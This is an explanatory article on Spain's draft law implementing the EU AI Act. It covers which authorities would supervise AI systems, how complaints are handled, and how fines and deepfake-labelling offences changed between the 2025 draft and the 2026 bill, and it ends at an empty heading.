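# Spain's draft law on the good use and governance of artificial intelligence, 2025–2026

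## What the EU AI Act left to Spain, and the first draft of March 2025

Spain's draft law on the good use and governance of artificial intelligence is a government proposal to put the European Union's AI Act into effect in Spain. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since August 2024. The Spanish law would name the public bodies that supervise AI systems, define the offences and set the fines. It would also add rules for the central government's own use of AI.

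On 11 March 2025 the cabinet adopted a preliminary version of the law (*anteproyecto*, the 2025 draft). On 26 May 2026 it approved a rewritten version for submission to Congress, the lower house of parliament (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). That version, bill 121/000096 (the 2026 bill), is still before Congress as of December 2026.

### The AI Act in outline

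The AI Act is essentially a product-safety law. Its legal basis is the treaty article that lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market. It covers AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU, even if they developed them elsewhere, and imposes stricter duties on systems that could do more harm. The Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), a dossier that the chamber's documentation department compiled in August, sorts AI into prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with specific transparency duties, and everything else.

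Prohibited practices are the uses of AI that Article 5 of the Act bans outright. *El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025), the press release on the first cabinet approval, gives the examples of a chatbot that identifies people with a gambling addiction and uses subliminal techniques to steer them to a betting site, and a toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges. The ban also covers software that works out people's political views or sexual orientation from their photographs, and systems that read employees' emotions to decide on promotion or dismissal, unless there is a medical or safety reason.

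High-risk systems are legal but subject to strict duties. They need risk management, technical documentation, data governance, stored records and a human who can oversee them. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of a regulated product, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device. Others are high-risk because of the field they are used in. The listed fields include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit, insurance, policing, border control, the courts and elections.

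The transparency duties are lighter. People should know when they are dealing with a machine. Deepfakes, which are images, audio or video made or altered by AI that falsely appear authentic, must carry a label. The Act imposes few or no duties on the remaining systems, which are the great majority.

Who has these duties depends mainly on two roles, provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants under its own brand is the provider and must build in the oversight, write the documentation and tell customers how the system works. A supermarket chain that sorts applications with the software is the deployer. It has its own duties about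 how it uses the tool and can also be fined for breaching them. A firm that builds such a tool for its own personnel department is both provider and deployer. Someone who makes a deepfake at home to amuse friends is neither for that deepfake. Importers, distributors, the EU representatives of foreign providers and manufacturers who build AI into their products also have duties, but most of the argument in Spain concerns providers and deployers.

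The European Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind the well-known chatbots, through its AI Office. The statement of reasons that opens the 2026 bill, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), accordingly leaves out any offence whose supervision EU law reserves to the Commission. But Article 3 lists providers of general-purpose models among those to whom the law applies, so a company reading only the articles could easily conclude that a Spanish authority may fine it for its model.

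### Why a directly applicable regulation needs a Spanish statute

An EU regulation binds people and companies in every member state without needing a national law to repeat it. The AI Act's bans therefore apply in Spain whatever Congress does with the bill, but Spain has to provide the enforcement.

The Act requires each member state to name at least one notifying authority, which approves and oversees the organisations that certify high-risk systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which inspects AI systems, orders corrections and imposes fines. It sets maximum fines, the highest being €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. According to the dossier of the Congreso de los Diputados, it leaves the states to decide the penalty procedure, the national rules on inspection and whatever else the authorities need to use their powers. The states must also give these authorities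 enough money, staff and technical means, and report to the Commission on these resources every two years.

In Spain, a ministerial order or a royal decree (a regulation that the cabinet approves) cannot establish these penalties. Under Law 40/2015, the general statute on the public sector, an authority may impose a penalty only where a rule with the rank of statute gives it that power, and only for conduct that such a rule had already defined as an offence. The AI Act alone does not meet these requirements. It groups breaches under broad ceilings for fines, but it does not specify which Spanish body may fine whom, or which breaches are minor, serious or very serious, the three grades of Spanish administrative law. The statement of reasons published by the Congreso de los Diputados likewise concludes that only a rule with the rank of statute can define offences, grade the penalties and assign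 the power to impose them.

The case for a statute is weaker for the list of authorities. The statement of reasons argues that the list also requires one because several levels of government and several regulated sectors are involved. But according to the dossier, Ireland named its authorities by regulation in July 2025, while its bill setting the penalties reached parliament only in June 2026. Spain put both into one draft law, so the list of authorities has to wait for the same parliamentary votes as the fines.

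Delay mattered because the AI Act set deadlines. Under its original timetable, the bans applied from 2 February 2025, and authorities could fine companies for breaching them from 2 August 2025. Every member state also needed a national sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI systems before they go on the market, by 2 August 2026. (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act in July 2026.) The ministry told the public that breaches of the bans would be punishable under the draft's penalty rules from August 2025, which would have required the draft to become law in less than five months.

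### AESIA and the first sandbox

Spain began setting up its AI supervisor well before the EU AI Act was adopted. The budget law for 2022, Law 22/2021, authorised the government to promote a law creating the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), with its own legal personality and assets, autonomy in its management, and administrative powers. Law 28/2022, which encourages start-ups, then created the agency. Parliament had to be involved, again because of Law 40/2015. According to AESIA's account of its origin, the agency could not exist until the requirements of Article 91 of that law were met.

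The agency's charter followed on 22 August 2023 and appeared in the official state gazette, the BOE, on 2 September as *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023). The agency has its seat in A Coruña, in Galicia. La Moncloa's *AESIA* (2024), a presentation from the prime minister's office in June 2024, described it as a central part of the national AI strategy that would let Spain benefit from AI while keeping the risks small. The EU adopted the AI Act that same month. Spain had therefore chartered the agency almost ten months before the regulation existed, but it still lacks the law that would let the agency impose fines under the Act.

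Spain also set up its sandbox before the AI Act was adopted. In a sandbox, the company and the authority agree on a plan for the tests; the authority then advises on the legal requirements, supervises the work and helps to find the risks. On 7 November 2023, while the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, the Spanish cabinet approved Royal Decree 817/2023, which let the government invite companies to take part in one. ESMARTCITY (2023), a trade news site, reported that Spain was working on the sandbox with the Commission to find out how the planned requirements could be put into practice. As the decree's full title indicates, participants would test their compliance with a proposed regulation, which could still change.

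More than a year later, in December 2024, the government opened the call for up to 12 high-risk systems. They were to spend a year in the sandbox, and the government would turn the lessons into technical guides for everyone else. In March 2025 the digital minister, Óscar López, said that Spain already had this tool and that companies could use it to test "calmly" how the rules would affect them, according to *The Government of Spain approves the law on preventing under-age drinking* (2025), La Moncloa's official English summary of that week's cabinet meeting. But the ministry's press release of the same day described the testing as still to come. At that point Spain had a decree and a call for candidates, which was still more than the AI Act required at that date.

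Article 11 of the 2026 bill makes AESIA responsible for the sandbox that the AI Act requires and lets other competent authorities open more, each in its own field. The bill also repeals Royal Decree 817/2023 because Spain now has to set up a new sandbox under the final Act, according to the statement of reasons from the Congreso de los Diputados.

### The cabinet meeting of 11 March 2025

López presented the 2025 draft at the press conference after the meeting. The minister justified a law on the "good use and governance" of AI by arguing that this powerful tool can be used to help research cancer and Alzheimer's disease, prevent natural disasters and discover medicines, but also to spread hoaxes and hatred and attack democracy. According to La Moncloa's summary, López also said AI could bring the Spanish economy 8% growth over ten years. The government described its approach as regulation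 that encourages innovation.

The draft assigned a supervisor to each class of AI system, with AESIA covering those not assigned to specialised bodies. It set penalties for prohibited practices and for breaches of the duties on high-risk systems, and it made failure to label a deepfake a serious offence. Much of the official presentation, however, described the AI Act rather than the draft. The gambling chatbot and the dangerous toy had already been illegal for five weeks when López spoke, and the draft would add fines for them.

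The government claimed one novelty, a "new digital right" to the provisional withdrawal of an AI system from the Spanish market after a serious incident such as a death. Calling this a right overstates it, because the supervising authority would decide on the withdrawal and nothing in the ministry's description lets an injured person demand one. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its summary of the draft, listed this kind of step among the provisional measures, which would let an authority order changes to a system, forbid its sale, recall it, warn the public and, in extreme cases, have the system destroyed. Final fines would be published and reported to the European Commission. The firm also read the draft as allowing authorities to assess the damage and set compensation for those affected, which it thought could make a breach considerably more expensive for a company. It headed that point "(Civil?)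 Damage redress", and the question mark seems fair because courts ordinarily set compensation.

Coverage abroad focused on the labelling rule. Reuters' *Spain to impose massive fines for not labelling AI-generated content* (2025) reported that the government had approved a bill imposing these fines on companies. Failure to label was one of many offences in the text, and calling the draft a bill was premature because it had not yet gone to parliament.

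### From anteproyecto to law

The Spanish cabinet approves a government bill twice. It first approves an *anteproyecto*, a draft for consultation. The public and interested organisations can then comment, and advisory bodies deliver the reports that the law requires. The responsible ministry revises the text, and the cabinet approves it again as a *proyecto de ley* (bill) and sends it to parliament. On 11 March 2025, the cabinet approved the AI text as an *anteproyecto* and, at the same meeting, sent a bill against under-age drinking to parliament.

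The government chose the urgent procedure for the AI draft. Under the statute that governs the cabinet's work, this halves the deadlines for preparing a bill and drops the early consultation that normally precedes drafting. It keeps the hearing on the draft itself but shortens it. ESMARTCITY (2025) gave 26 March as the last day for comments, fifteen days after the cabinet meeting, which left companies and associations little time to study the penalty regime and reply. The urgent procedure covered only the government's own preparations, and the second approval still came more than fourteen months after the first.

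Once a bill reaches Congress, the chamber's governing board, the *Mesa*, publishes it, assigns it to a committee and sets a deadline for amendments. The committee considers the amendments and issues a report, and Congress votes. The Senate can then amend the text or veto it, but Congress can overrule the Senate. The king signs the law and the BOE publishes it.

The 2025 draft began as an ordinary law, which needs only more votes in favour than against. The 2026 bill is an organic law, the form the Spanish constitution requires for matters such as fundamental rights and elections. To pass, it needs the votes of at least 176 of the 350 deputies in Congress, an absolute majority, in a final vote on the whole text.

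## Who would supervise which AI systems

The 2026 bill names six national market surveillance authorities. It adds the regional data protection authorities and the regulators that already inspect products such as toys and lifts, and it makes a department of the digital ministry the notifying authority. The AI Act determined much of this division. It leaves AI in regulated products to the existing product regulators and generally places banks' and insurers' systems under financial supervisors. Under the Act, bodies as independent as a data protection authority must supervise AI used in policing, border control, the courts and elections. Spain had more discretion over fields such as education, hiring and public benefits, and assigned them to AESIA.

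The table follows Articles 4 and 5 of the bill in the text that the Congreso de los Diputados published.

| Authority | What it would supervise | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| AESIA | Critical infrastructure, education, hiring and staff management, public benefits and other essential services, most emotion recognition, radio equipment, transparency duties, and any duty that Article 5 gives to nobody else | A program that marks school exams |
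| AEPD and regional data protection authorities | Facial recognition and other biometric identification outside policing, the courts and elections; migration, asylum and border control | Software that helps officials assess visa applications |
| CGPJ | Policing, the courts, and biometric systems for either | A tool that helps a judge research case law |
| Bank of Spain | Credit scoring by the financial firms under its supervision | The score behind a mortgage decision |
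| CNMV, the securities regulator | Credit scoring by the investment firms under its supervision | A broker's check on a customer who wants to buy shares with borrowed money |
| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Software that sets the price of a health policy |
| Existing product regulators | High-risk AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, except radio equipment | Software that reads X-rays |
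| Directorate-General for AI (notifying authority) | The organisations that certify high-risk systems, except those that certify regulated products | A laboratory that wants to certify facial-recognition software |

The Directorate-General for AI would rely on ENAC, Spain's national accreditation body, to assess the certifiers. If a product regulator reports that it lacks the money, staff or technical means to supervise AI, AESIA would do that work until the regulator reports that it has them. Under Article 6, AESIA would also be the single point of contact for the European Commission, other member states and the public.

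### Who enforces the bans

The bill divides the AI Act's eight original prohibited practices among three bodies. AESIA would enforce the bans on subliminal manipulation, on exploiting people's age, disability or poverty, on social scoring, and on reading emotions at work or in education. The AEPD and its regional counterparts would enforce the bans on building facial recognition databases by harvesting images from the internet or security cameras, and on inferring race, political views or sexual orientation from biometric data.

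The CGPJ would enforce two bans that concern crime. One forbids using a personal profile, such as family history, education or place of residence, to predict that someone will commit a crime, as the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública explained in 2025. The other bars police from identifying people remotely in real time in public places, with narrow exceptions.

Article 5 of the bill does not assign enforcement of two bans to any authority. One covers AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes, and the other covers AI-made child sexual abuse material, which La Moncloa's slide presentation *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026) lists separately. A residual clause lets the cabinet choose the authority later and makes AESIA responsible until it does. The EU agreed to the deepfake ban on 7 May 2026, nineteen days before the cabinet approved the bill. Ministerio para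 la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), the press release on the second cabinet approval, credits the ban to a Spanish initiative that followed the scandal over nude images of women and minors produced by Grok, the chatbot on X.

### What changed from the 2025 draft

The full text of the 2025 draft, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Anteproyecto de Ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, assigned several of these responsibilities differently. It gave the AEPD responsibility for police systems and both bans on crime-related AI, which the bill assigns to the CGPJ. It gave AESIA responsibility for most ordinary facial recognition and the ban on harvesting faces, which the bill assigns to the AEPD. For the courts, the draft designated the CGPJ's data protection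 directorate, whereas the bill designates the council itself. The bill also moves the power to choose supervisors for new areas from a secretary of state to the whole cabinet.

The draft law now assigns supervision of AI systems used in elections to AESIA instead of the Central Electoral Board, which oversees Spanish elections. The transfer would take effect only after the agency is reformed.

### One case: a bank's credit score

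Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because of a score that software calculated from the applicant's income, spending and address. The Bank of Spain would lead supervision of the software, because it supervises the bank and the software is used directly in the bank's lending. It could inspect the software, order corrections and impose a fine.

The AEPD is also involved because the score uses personal data. It keeps all its powers under data protection law and could open a separate case, but its role in the AI case is advisory. Under Article 5.11, an authority whose decision may affect another authority's interests or powers must ask for that authority's opinion before deciding, and the other has ten working days to reply. The 2025 draft contained the same duty without a deadline. The Bank of Spain would therefore have to consult the AEPD, but the article does not oblige it to follow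 the advice. It would have to consult AESIA only if the decision concerned AESIA's field, for instance because the applicant had dealt with a chatbot that did not disclose that it was a machine.

If the Bank of Spain and the AEPD disagree, they can refer the matter to a joint commission of all the market surveillance authorities, including the regional ones. AESIA chairs the commission and runs its secretariat. The commission exchanges information and good practice and may adopt decisions, but these do not bind the CGPJ or independent administrative authorities such as the AEPD. The bill does not specify whether the Bank of Spain, which has its own law on autonomy, is one of these authorities. The omission may matter little, since the commission can only promote common criteria by consensus among the remaining authorities.

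AESIA can bring the two authorities together and seek agreement, but it cannot decide between them, so La Moncloa overstates its role by calling it the "árbitro", or referee, of the system. If the authorities continued to interpret the same AI system differently, the courts would have to settle the matter.

The same credit-scoring software could also have different supervisors at a bank and at a phone company. Neither the Bank of Spain nor the CNMV normally supervises a phone company that scores customers before selling them a handset on instalments. Article 5 leaves credit scoring out of AESIA's list of essential services, so AESIA would apparently supervise this case only through the residual clause.

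### Complaints and whistleblowers

A person refused a mortgage could complain under Article 9 of the draft law, as could any other person or company with reason to believe that someone has breached the AI Act. All complaints would go to AESIA, so the applicant would not have to work out which authority is responsible. AESIA would then have ten working days to forward the complaint, in this case to the Bank of Spain. The Bank of Spain could ask for more information, inspect the system, order the lender to correct it, open a penalty case, or shelve the complaint and give reasons.

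Filing a complaint would not make the complainant a party to any penalty case. The statement of reasons treats complaints as a way to detect breaches, and the article follows the general Spanish rule that the authority opens penalty cases on its own initiative. On this view, the case is between the state and the accused company, and the complainant has no personal right to have the company punished.

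A complaint alone does not give the applicant a party's rights to see the file, submit evidence and challenge the result. Article 9 does not require the authority to send the complainant its reasons for shelving the matter. Someone who can show that the case directly affects their own rights may still be able to join it under general administrative law. The applicant would probably benefit from also complaining to the AEPD about the use of the data, because EU data protection law entitles a complainant to hear the outcome.

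In the 2025 draft, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública said that any citizen could start a penalty case by reporting anonymously to AESIA. But Article 9 of the bill has no such provision.

Article 10 protects people who report a breach they learned about through a working or professional relationship. A bank employee who knows that nobody tested the bank's scoring model for bias could report this, anonymously if they prefer, through the channels of Law 2/2023, Spain's whistleblower statute. The employee would have a right to confidentiality and to protection against reprisals such as dismissal. The Independent Authority for Whistleblower Protection or its regional equivalents would be responsible for that protection. Article 10 does not cover the bank's customers.

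### Many supervisors and no new money

In a legal study of the 2025 draft, Jove Villares (2025) identified the areas where authorities' responsibilities were most likely to overlap and examined how the regions could take part in supervision. The bill gives the regions a limited role, through their data protection authorities and seats on the joint commission.

The government replies that it is using existing sector authorities, not creating a new network. The statement of reasons adds that supervisors need expertise in the field. The expertise argument is convincing for X-ray software or lifts, where a regulator that knows the product can learn about AI more easily than AESIA can learn medicine or engineering. It is much less convincing for biometrics. If a shop installs cameras that recognise customers' faces and also read their moods, the AEPD would supervise the recognition and AESIA the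 mood reading. The AEPD would supervise both at a border post, and the CGPJ would supervise both in a police station. Neither EU product law nor the special rules for banks requires two supervisors for the shop's cameras.

Funding is another problem. The AEPD (2026) gave its official opinion on a version of the text between the 2025 draft and the bill. In its impact report, the government had put the budgetary cost at zero, arguing that AESIA already had staff and could help the other authorities by agreement. The AEPD objected that this falls short of the resources the AI Act requires for every national authority, and that technical help from AESIA would not cover complaints, incident records, product withdrawals or public warnings. It estimated its own costs at €3 million for a new AI department with 31 posts and 7 support posts, plus €450,000 for seven posts to cover tasks that the later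 version had added.

The AEPD's objection is sound, even though the agency has an obvious interest in a larger budget and made its estimate before police systems were transferred to the CGPJ. The transfer moves the work to another body without removing the cost. An authority that must borrow staff from AESIA also depends on AESIA, whatever its legal status.

The government changed several provisions that the AEPD had objected to on grounds of independence. After a serious incident, AESIA may now propose, promote or coordinate measures, but it may no longer adopt them itself in another authority's field. Instead of sending AESIA an annual report on their resources, the other authorities now report to the Commission through AESIA as contact point. AESIA may help them exercise public powers only where this does not affect their independence. The AEPD had asked to be fully exempt from such help,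 but the government did not grant the exemption.

### AESIA's independence and the election gap

AESIA is a state agency attached to the digital ministry, which promotes the Spanish AI industry. Under its charter (BOE, 2023), the agency also publishes compliance guides and helps companies make the changes they need. Many regulators both advise and inspect. AESIA's position is harder because it would have to take action against companies that its parent ministry wants to attract, and against systems that other ministries use. The AI Act requires all national authorities to exercise their powers independently.

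The bill's second additional provision promises a reform of AESIA. The agency would take no instructions from any public or private body and would have sufficient resources. Its directors would be appointed for fixed terms through a transparent procedure and could be dismissed only on listed grounds.

These are serious guarantees, but the draft law sets no deadline for putting them in place. The statement of reasons gives six months as the maximum for adapting the agency, whereas the provision itself only requires the government to start the necessary legislation within six months of the law's entry into force. The provision also doesn't specify what kind of body AESIA would become. It refers to Article 84 of Law 40/2015, which covers several kinds of public body, including state agencies, which AESIA already is, and independent authorities like the AEPD. Ireland's approach is more direct.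 Its bill on penalties would itself set up the national AI office as an independent statutory body, according to the August dossier of the Congreso de los Diputados.

In most fields AESIA could start inspecting and fining as soon as the Spanish law took effect. The exception is elections, where the eighth final provision postpones AESIA's role until the reform of the agency enters into force. That role covers high-risk systems meant to influence the result of a vote or how people vote, and biometric systems in elections, but not tools that only help to organise a campaign.

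Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires a data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions of independence, to supervise AI used in elections, policing, border control and the courts. This requirement is probably the reason for the delay, which suggests that AESIA does not yet meet that standard.

The bill drops the Central Electoral Board as supervisor of election systems and does not clearly name a replacement for the period before AESIA's reform. The residual clause gives AESIA the cases that the law does not expressly cover, but the law does expressly cover elections. If the clause applied anyway, AESIA would supervise election systems before its reform, and the postponement would have no effect. If it did not apply, Spain would have no authority to supervise them. This may soon matter in practice, because a general election is due in 2027.

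### Police and tax systems

On 31 October 2024, the General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) asked to become the market surveillance authority for AI systems that may affect the administration of justice, so as to protect judicial independence (BOE, 2026). The 2025 draft gave the CGPJ this role and left police systems with the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD).

The AEPD proposed in its opinion that supervision of AI for preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime be moved to the CGPJ and the public prosecutor's office, because they already supervise the use of personal data in judicial proceedings. The bill partly follows this advice, giving the work to the CGPJ but not to the prosecutors.

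The argument is stronger for prosecution than for policing. Police may search a database for a face long before any judge sees the case, and the AEPD ordinarily supervises police use of personal data. The statement of reasons justifies the choice of the CGPJ only for systems used in the justice system, so it does not explain why the CGPJ should supervise police systems.

The choice is still probably lawful. Article 74(8) allows a state to designate a body other than a data protection authority if it meets the same conditions of independence, and the CGPJ is a constitutional body separate from the government. But the article also bars market surveillance from interfering with judges' judicial work. The CGPJ does not try cases, though it appoints senior judges and is responsible for judicial discipline. If it had approved a police tool, a judge who later ruled on evidence from that tool would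 also be judging the council's work. The judge would remain free to reject the evidence, so this is more a reason for safeguards than a decisive objection.

The greater worry is whether the CGPJ would have the capacity to do the work. The AI Act requires the market surveillance authority to certify some biometric systems used by the police, as well as supervise them. The CGPJ would therefore have to assess a facial-recognition system before the police could use it and inspect it afterwards, which would require engineers as well as lawyers. Its task on real-time identification would be simpler, because for now it would be enforcing a complete ban. The AI Act permits exceptions only where national law provides for them. The 2025 draft would have let administrative courts authorise exceptions, but the bill contains no such procedure.

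The bill could leave the tax authority's anti-fraud AI systems unsupervised. Its first final provision makes these systems confidential where knowledge of them could weaken enforcement, and forbids disclosure to taxpayers and to "bodies outside" tax administration. AEDAF (2026), the Spanish association of tax advisers, warns that this could deny the AEPD and AESIA access to such systems, and the wording supports that reading. EU law prevails over a conflicting Spanish statute, so the supervisors could still rely on the AI Act where it gives them access, but they might have to go to court to get it.

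AEDAF also alleges that the government added the provision too late for the mandatory opinions to cover it, and that it ignored warnings from the Council of State, the CGPJ and the state's lawyers about the need for "guarantees and limits". These claims are hard to reconcile unless the warnings concerned an earlier wording or came outside the formal opinions. Congress could remove the doubt about access by exempting the market surveillance authorities from the ban on disclosure.

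## Offences, fines and unlabelled deepfakes

All the supervisors would apply the same list of offences and fines. The bill published by the Congreso de los Diputados and the 2025 draft both use Spain's three usual classes of offence, but the draft gave each class a minimum fine as well as a maximum. Article 99 of the AI Act sets maximum fines by the kind of duty a company breaches.

### Three scales of fines

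The percentages below are of worldwide turnover in the previous year. For a large company, the maximum fine is the fixed amount or the percentage, whichever is higher.

| Class and example | 2025 draft | 2026 bill | AI Act, Article 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious, prohibited practice: scoring people's social behaviour to refuse them a grant | €7,500,001 to €35m, or 2% to 7% | Up to €35m or 7% | Up to €35m or 7% |
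| Very serious, high-risk system: not reporting a death that the system caused | €7,500,001 to €15m, or 2% to 3% | Up to €15m or 3% | Up to €15m or 3% |
| Serious: selling an AI inspection robot without a quality-management system | €500,001 to €7.5m, or 1% to 2% | Up to €7.5m or 1% | Up to €15m or 3% for most duties; €7.5m or 1% for misleading information |
| Minor: leaving the provider's contact details off a high-risk system | €6,000 to €500,000, or 0.5% to 1% | Up to €500,000 or 0.5% | Up to €15m or 3% for most duties; €7.5m or 1% for incorrect or incomplete information |

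The bill drops the minimum fines. Article 31 instead requires the authority to weigh the harm, the number of people affected, and the company's size, profits, intent and cooperation. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública presented this as flexibility. The change is sensible because the AI Act has no minimums, and under the draft a very large company that accidentally omitted one label for a few hours would have owed at least 1% of its turnover.

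The lower percentages are harder to defend. The ceiling falls from 2% to 1% of turnover for serious offences and from 1% to 0.5% for minor ones, and the statement of reasons does not explain either reduction.

The bill also bases fines only on the offender's own turnover. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's text of the 2025 draft applied the percentages to the turnover of the whole corporate group, so that a large group could not reduce its fine by acting through a small company. The EU's Court of Justice has read wording similar to the bill's in data protection law as covering the whole economic unit, so an authority might still be able to use group turnover, but it would probably have to win that argument in court first.

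The bill would also treat repeat offenders more leniently. Under the draft, a second serious offence of the same kind within two years generally became very serious, whereas under the bill repetition affects only the amount of the fine.

### Offences that changed class

The bill raises two offences in the draft from minor to serious: giving an authority misleading information and failing to enter a high-risk system in the EU's register. It lowers several others to minor, including an importer's failure to put its name on the packaging and a provider's failure to show, when an authority asks, that a high-risk system meets the requirements. The draft classed disobeying an authority's final order to correct a dangerous system as very serious. The bill has no separate offence for this, though it treats disobeying a provisional order as serious.

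The bill is inconsistent on police facial recognition. The draft made it a very serious offence for police to identify people in real time without a judge's authorisation, or to exceed that authorisation. Article 21.3 of the bill makes the same conduct a serious offence, but Article 14 still lists breaching the underlying ban as a very serious one. Under Article 33, the graver penalty applies where one act fits two offences.

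The AEPD objected to punishing breaches of an authorisation procedure that Spain has not created, and asked the government to remove these offences until the procedure exists. The government kept them but lowered their class. Keeping them is defensible as preparation for a later law, but nobody can yet tell whether they will fit it. Police who search recorded footage for a suspect without requesting the authorisation that the AI Act requires would commit only a minor offence. The earlier draft treated even a delay of more than 72 hours in requesting it as serious.

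The AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. The draft made failure to do so a serious offence, but the bill does not punish it. The government can answer that the bill leaves labour law and the labour inspectorate's powers intact, and that a 2021 law already entitles workers' representatives to information about such algorithms. That law helps less in small firms that have no representatives. The bill still punishes an employer who fails to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

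### The duty to label deepfakes

Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, a deployer who makes or alters an image, recording or video that is a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. For example, a travel agency that posts an AI-made video of a real actor praising its hotels must label it. The label must be clear and appear no later than when people first encounter the content, so a notice in the last seconds of the video would come too late.

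The duty to disclose deepfakes does not apply where the law authorises their use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The duty is lighter for work that is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. The maker must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. A satirical programme could probably do this in its opening titles.

A separate duty applies to AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception does not cover video, so a news site that knowingly publishes a deepfake video it has made must label it, even if its staff checked it carefully.

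Article 21.1(b) of the bill makes it a serious offence to breach either duty. The exceptions still apply even though the article does not repeat them, because the offence consists of breaching Article 50(4).

The draft classed failure to label a deepfake as a serious offence, with fines of €500,001 to €7.5 million or 1% to 2% of turnover. Some press reports in March 2025 instead gave the fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover, figures the draft reserved for prohibited practices. Crónica Económica reported the range correctly. The press release from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública may have caused the mistake, because its paragraph on deepfakes gave no amount and the range for serious offences appeared further up. Under the 2% ceiling, a company with a turnover above €1.75 billion could still have faced a fine of more than €35 million for a missing label.

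### The fine for one unlabelled video

Under the bill, a company with a turnover of €2 billion that publishes an unlabelled deepfake in an advertisement could be fined up to €20 million, because the ceiling is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. Under the draft, €20 million would have been the minimum fine and €40 million the maximum. The AI Act's ceiling for the same breach is 3% of turnover, or €60 million.

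The government's case that the lower Spanish ceiling is lawful relies on the words "up to" in Article 99 and on the Act's requirement that member states write the rules on penalties. Spanish law also requires offences to be graded, so some breaches must carry lower fines than others. According to the statement of reasons, the bill's ceilings match the thresholds of Article 99.

That last claim is true only of the very serious offences. For most serious offences, the bill caps fines at half the Act's fixed amount and a third of its percentage. The only offence left in the bill's €15 million tier is failure to report a serious incident. A supervisor could therefore never use the upper two thirds of the EU's range to fine a large company for unlabelled deepfakes, even if the company deliberately published hundreds during an election campaign. The better reading of Article 99 is probably that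 states may grade breaches but must keep the full range available for the worst cases, though the Court of Justice would have to settle this.

A Spanish authority could not fine the company €60 million under the AI Act alone. Congress could fix this by classifying deliberate or large-scale breaches of the labelling duty as very serious offences.

For small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, the authority may apply whichever ceiling is lower. A design studio with a turnover of €4 million would then face a fine of at most €40,000 under the bill, compared with €120,000 under the AI Act. The bill makes the lower ceiling optional, but the English text of the Act makes it compulsory, so the studio would have a good argument that the authority must apply it.

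Both companies could then halve their fines. Article 40 takes 25% off the proposed amount for admitting liability and another 25% for paying before the decision. The draft offered 20% for each, and 25% only to smaller firms. If fined the maximum, the large company would pay €10 million and the studio €20,000 after both reductions. Spain's general law on administrative procedure already requires reductions of at least 20% for each step, and they spare the authority a long case. But they also widen the gap with the AI Act, since the large company could end the most serious kind of case by paying a sixth of the EU maximum.

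A company that takes the discount and then appeals must pay it back. The AEPD had proposed this rule, citing a 1990 judgment in which the Constitutional Court held that a taxpayer who agrees to a penalty and then contests it can lose the benefit of having agreed. The agency also wanted companies to give up their right to submit arguments during the case, but the government left that condition out of the bill.

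### Private individuals and victims

A teenager who makes a nude deepfake of a classmate commits no offence under the bill, because private users have no labelling duty. The earlier draft applied only to companies, other legal persons and public bodies, but under the bill a self-employed influencer who publishes an unlabelled deepfake for a client could also be fined.

The labelling rule also does not address the main harm, because a correctly labelled sexual deepfake complies with Article 50(4) and still humiliates the person it shows. Victims have to rely on criminal law, data protection law and civil claims over their honour, privacy and image. The government proposed a specific crime for sexual deepfakes in a separate bill on protecting minors online. If an unlabelled deepfake may also be a crime, the AI supervisor must pass the case to the courts and wait for their decision.

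The bill also drops the draft's rule that let the authority set compensation, so the victim would have to bring and pay for a separate claim. The bill's provisions on early payment still mention compensation.

### The ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes

The EU took a different approach to sexual deepfakes by banning the tools that make them. France backed the proposal Spain made after the Grok affair, and the ban of May 2026 covers placing such systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública. The ban fills part of the gap left by the labelling rule, because a supervisor can act against the company behind an app even when the person who misuses it is a private individual.

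The bill sets no penalty for breaching this ban. Article 14 punishes only the eight practices originally banned by Article 5(1)(a) to (h) of the AI Act, and the new bans are not among them. Article 13 does not supply a penalty either, since it refers back to Article 14. Spanish law forbids authorities to extend an offence by analogy, so although AESIA would supervise the ban by default, it could not fine a company directly for breaking it.

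The authority could still order the system off the market under the AI Act's procedure for dangerous systems, and a company that ignored a provisional order would commit a serious offence. The maximum fine for that offence is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, compared with €35 million or 7% for breaching the other bans. The bill also dropped the draft's catch-all clause, which would have made any unlisted breach of the AI Act at least a minor offence.

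The drafters had no final text to cite in May because the EU did not amend the Act until July. But they anticipated new bans in Article 5's rules on supervision, and could have done the same in Article 14. Congress can close the gap by adding the new practices to the list.

### A wrong reference in Article 17

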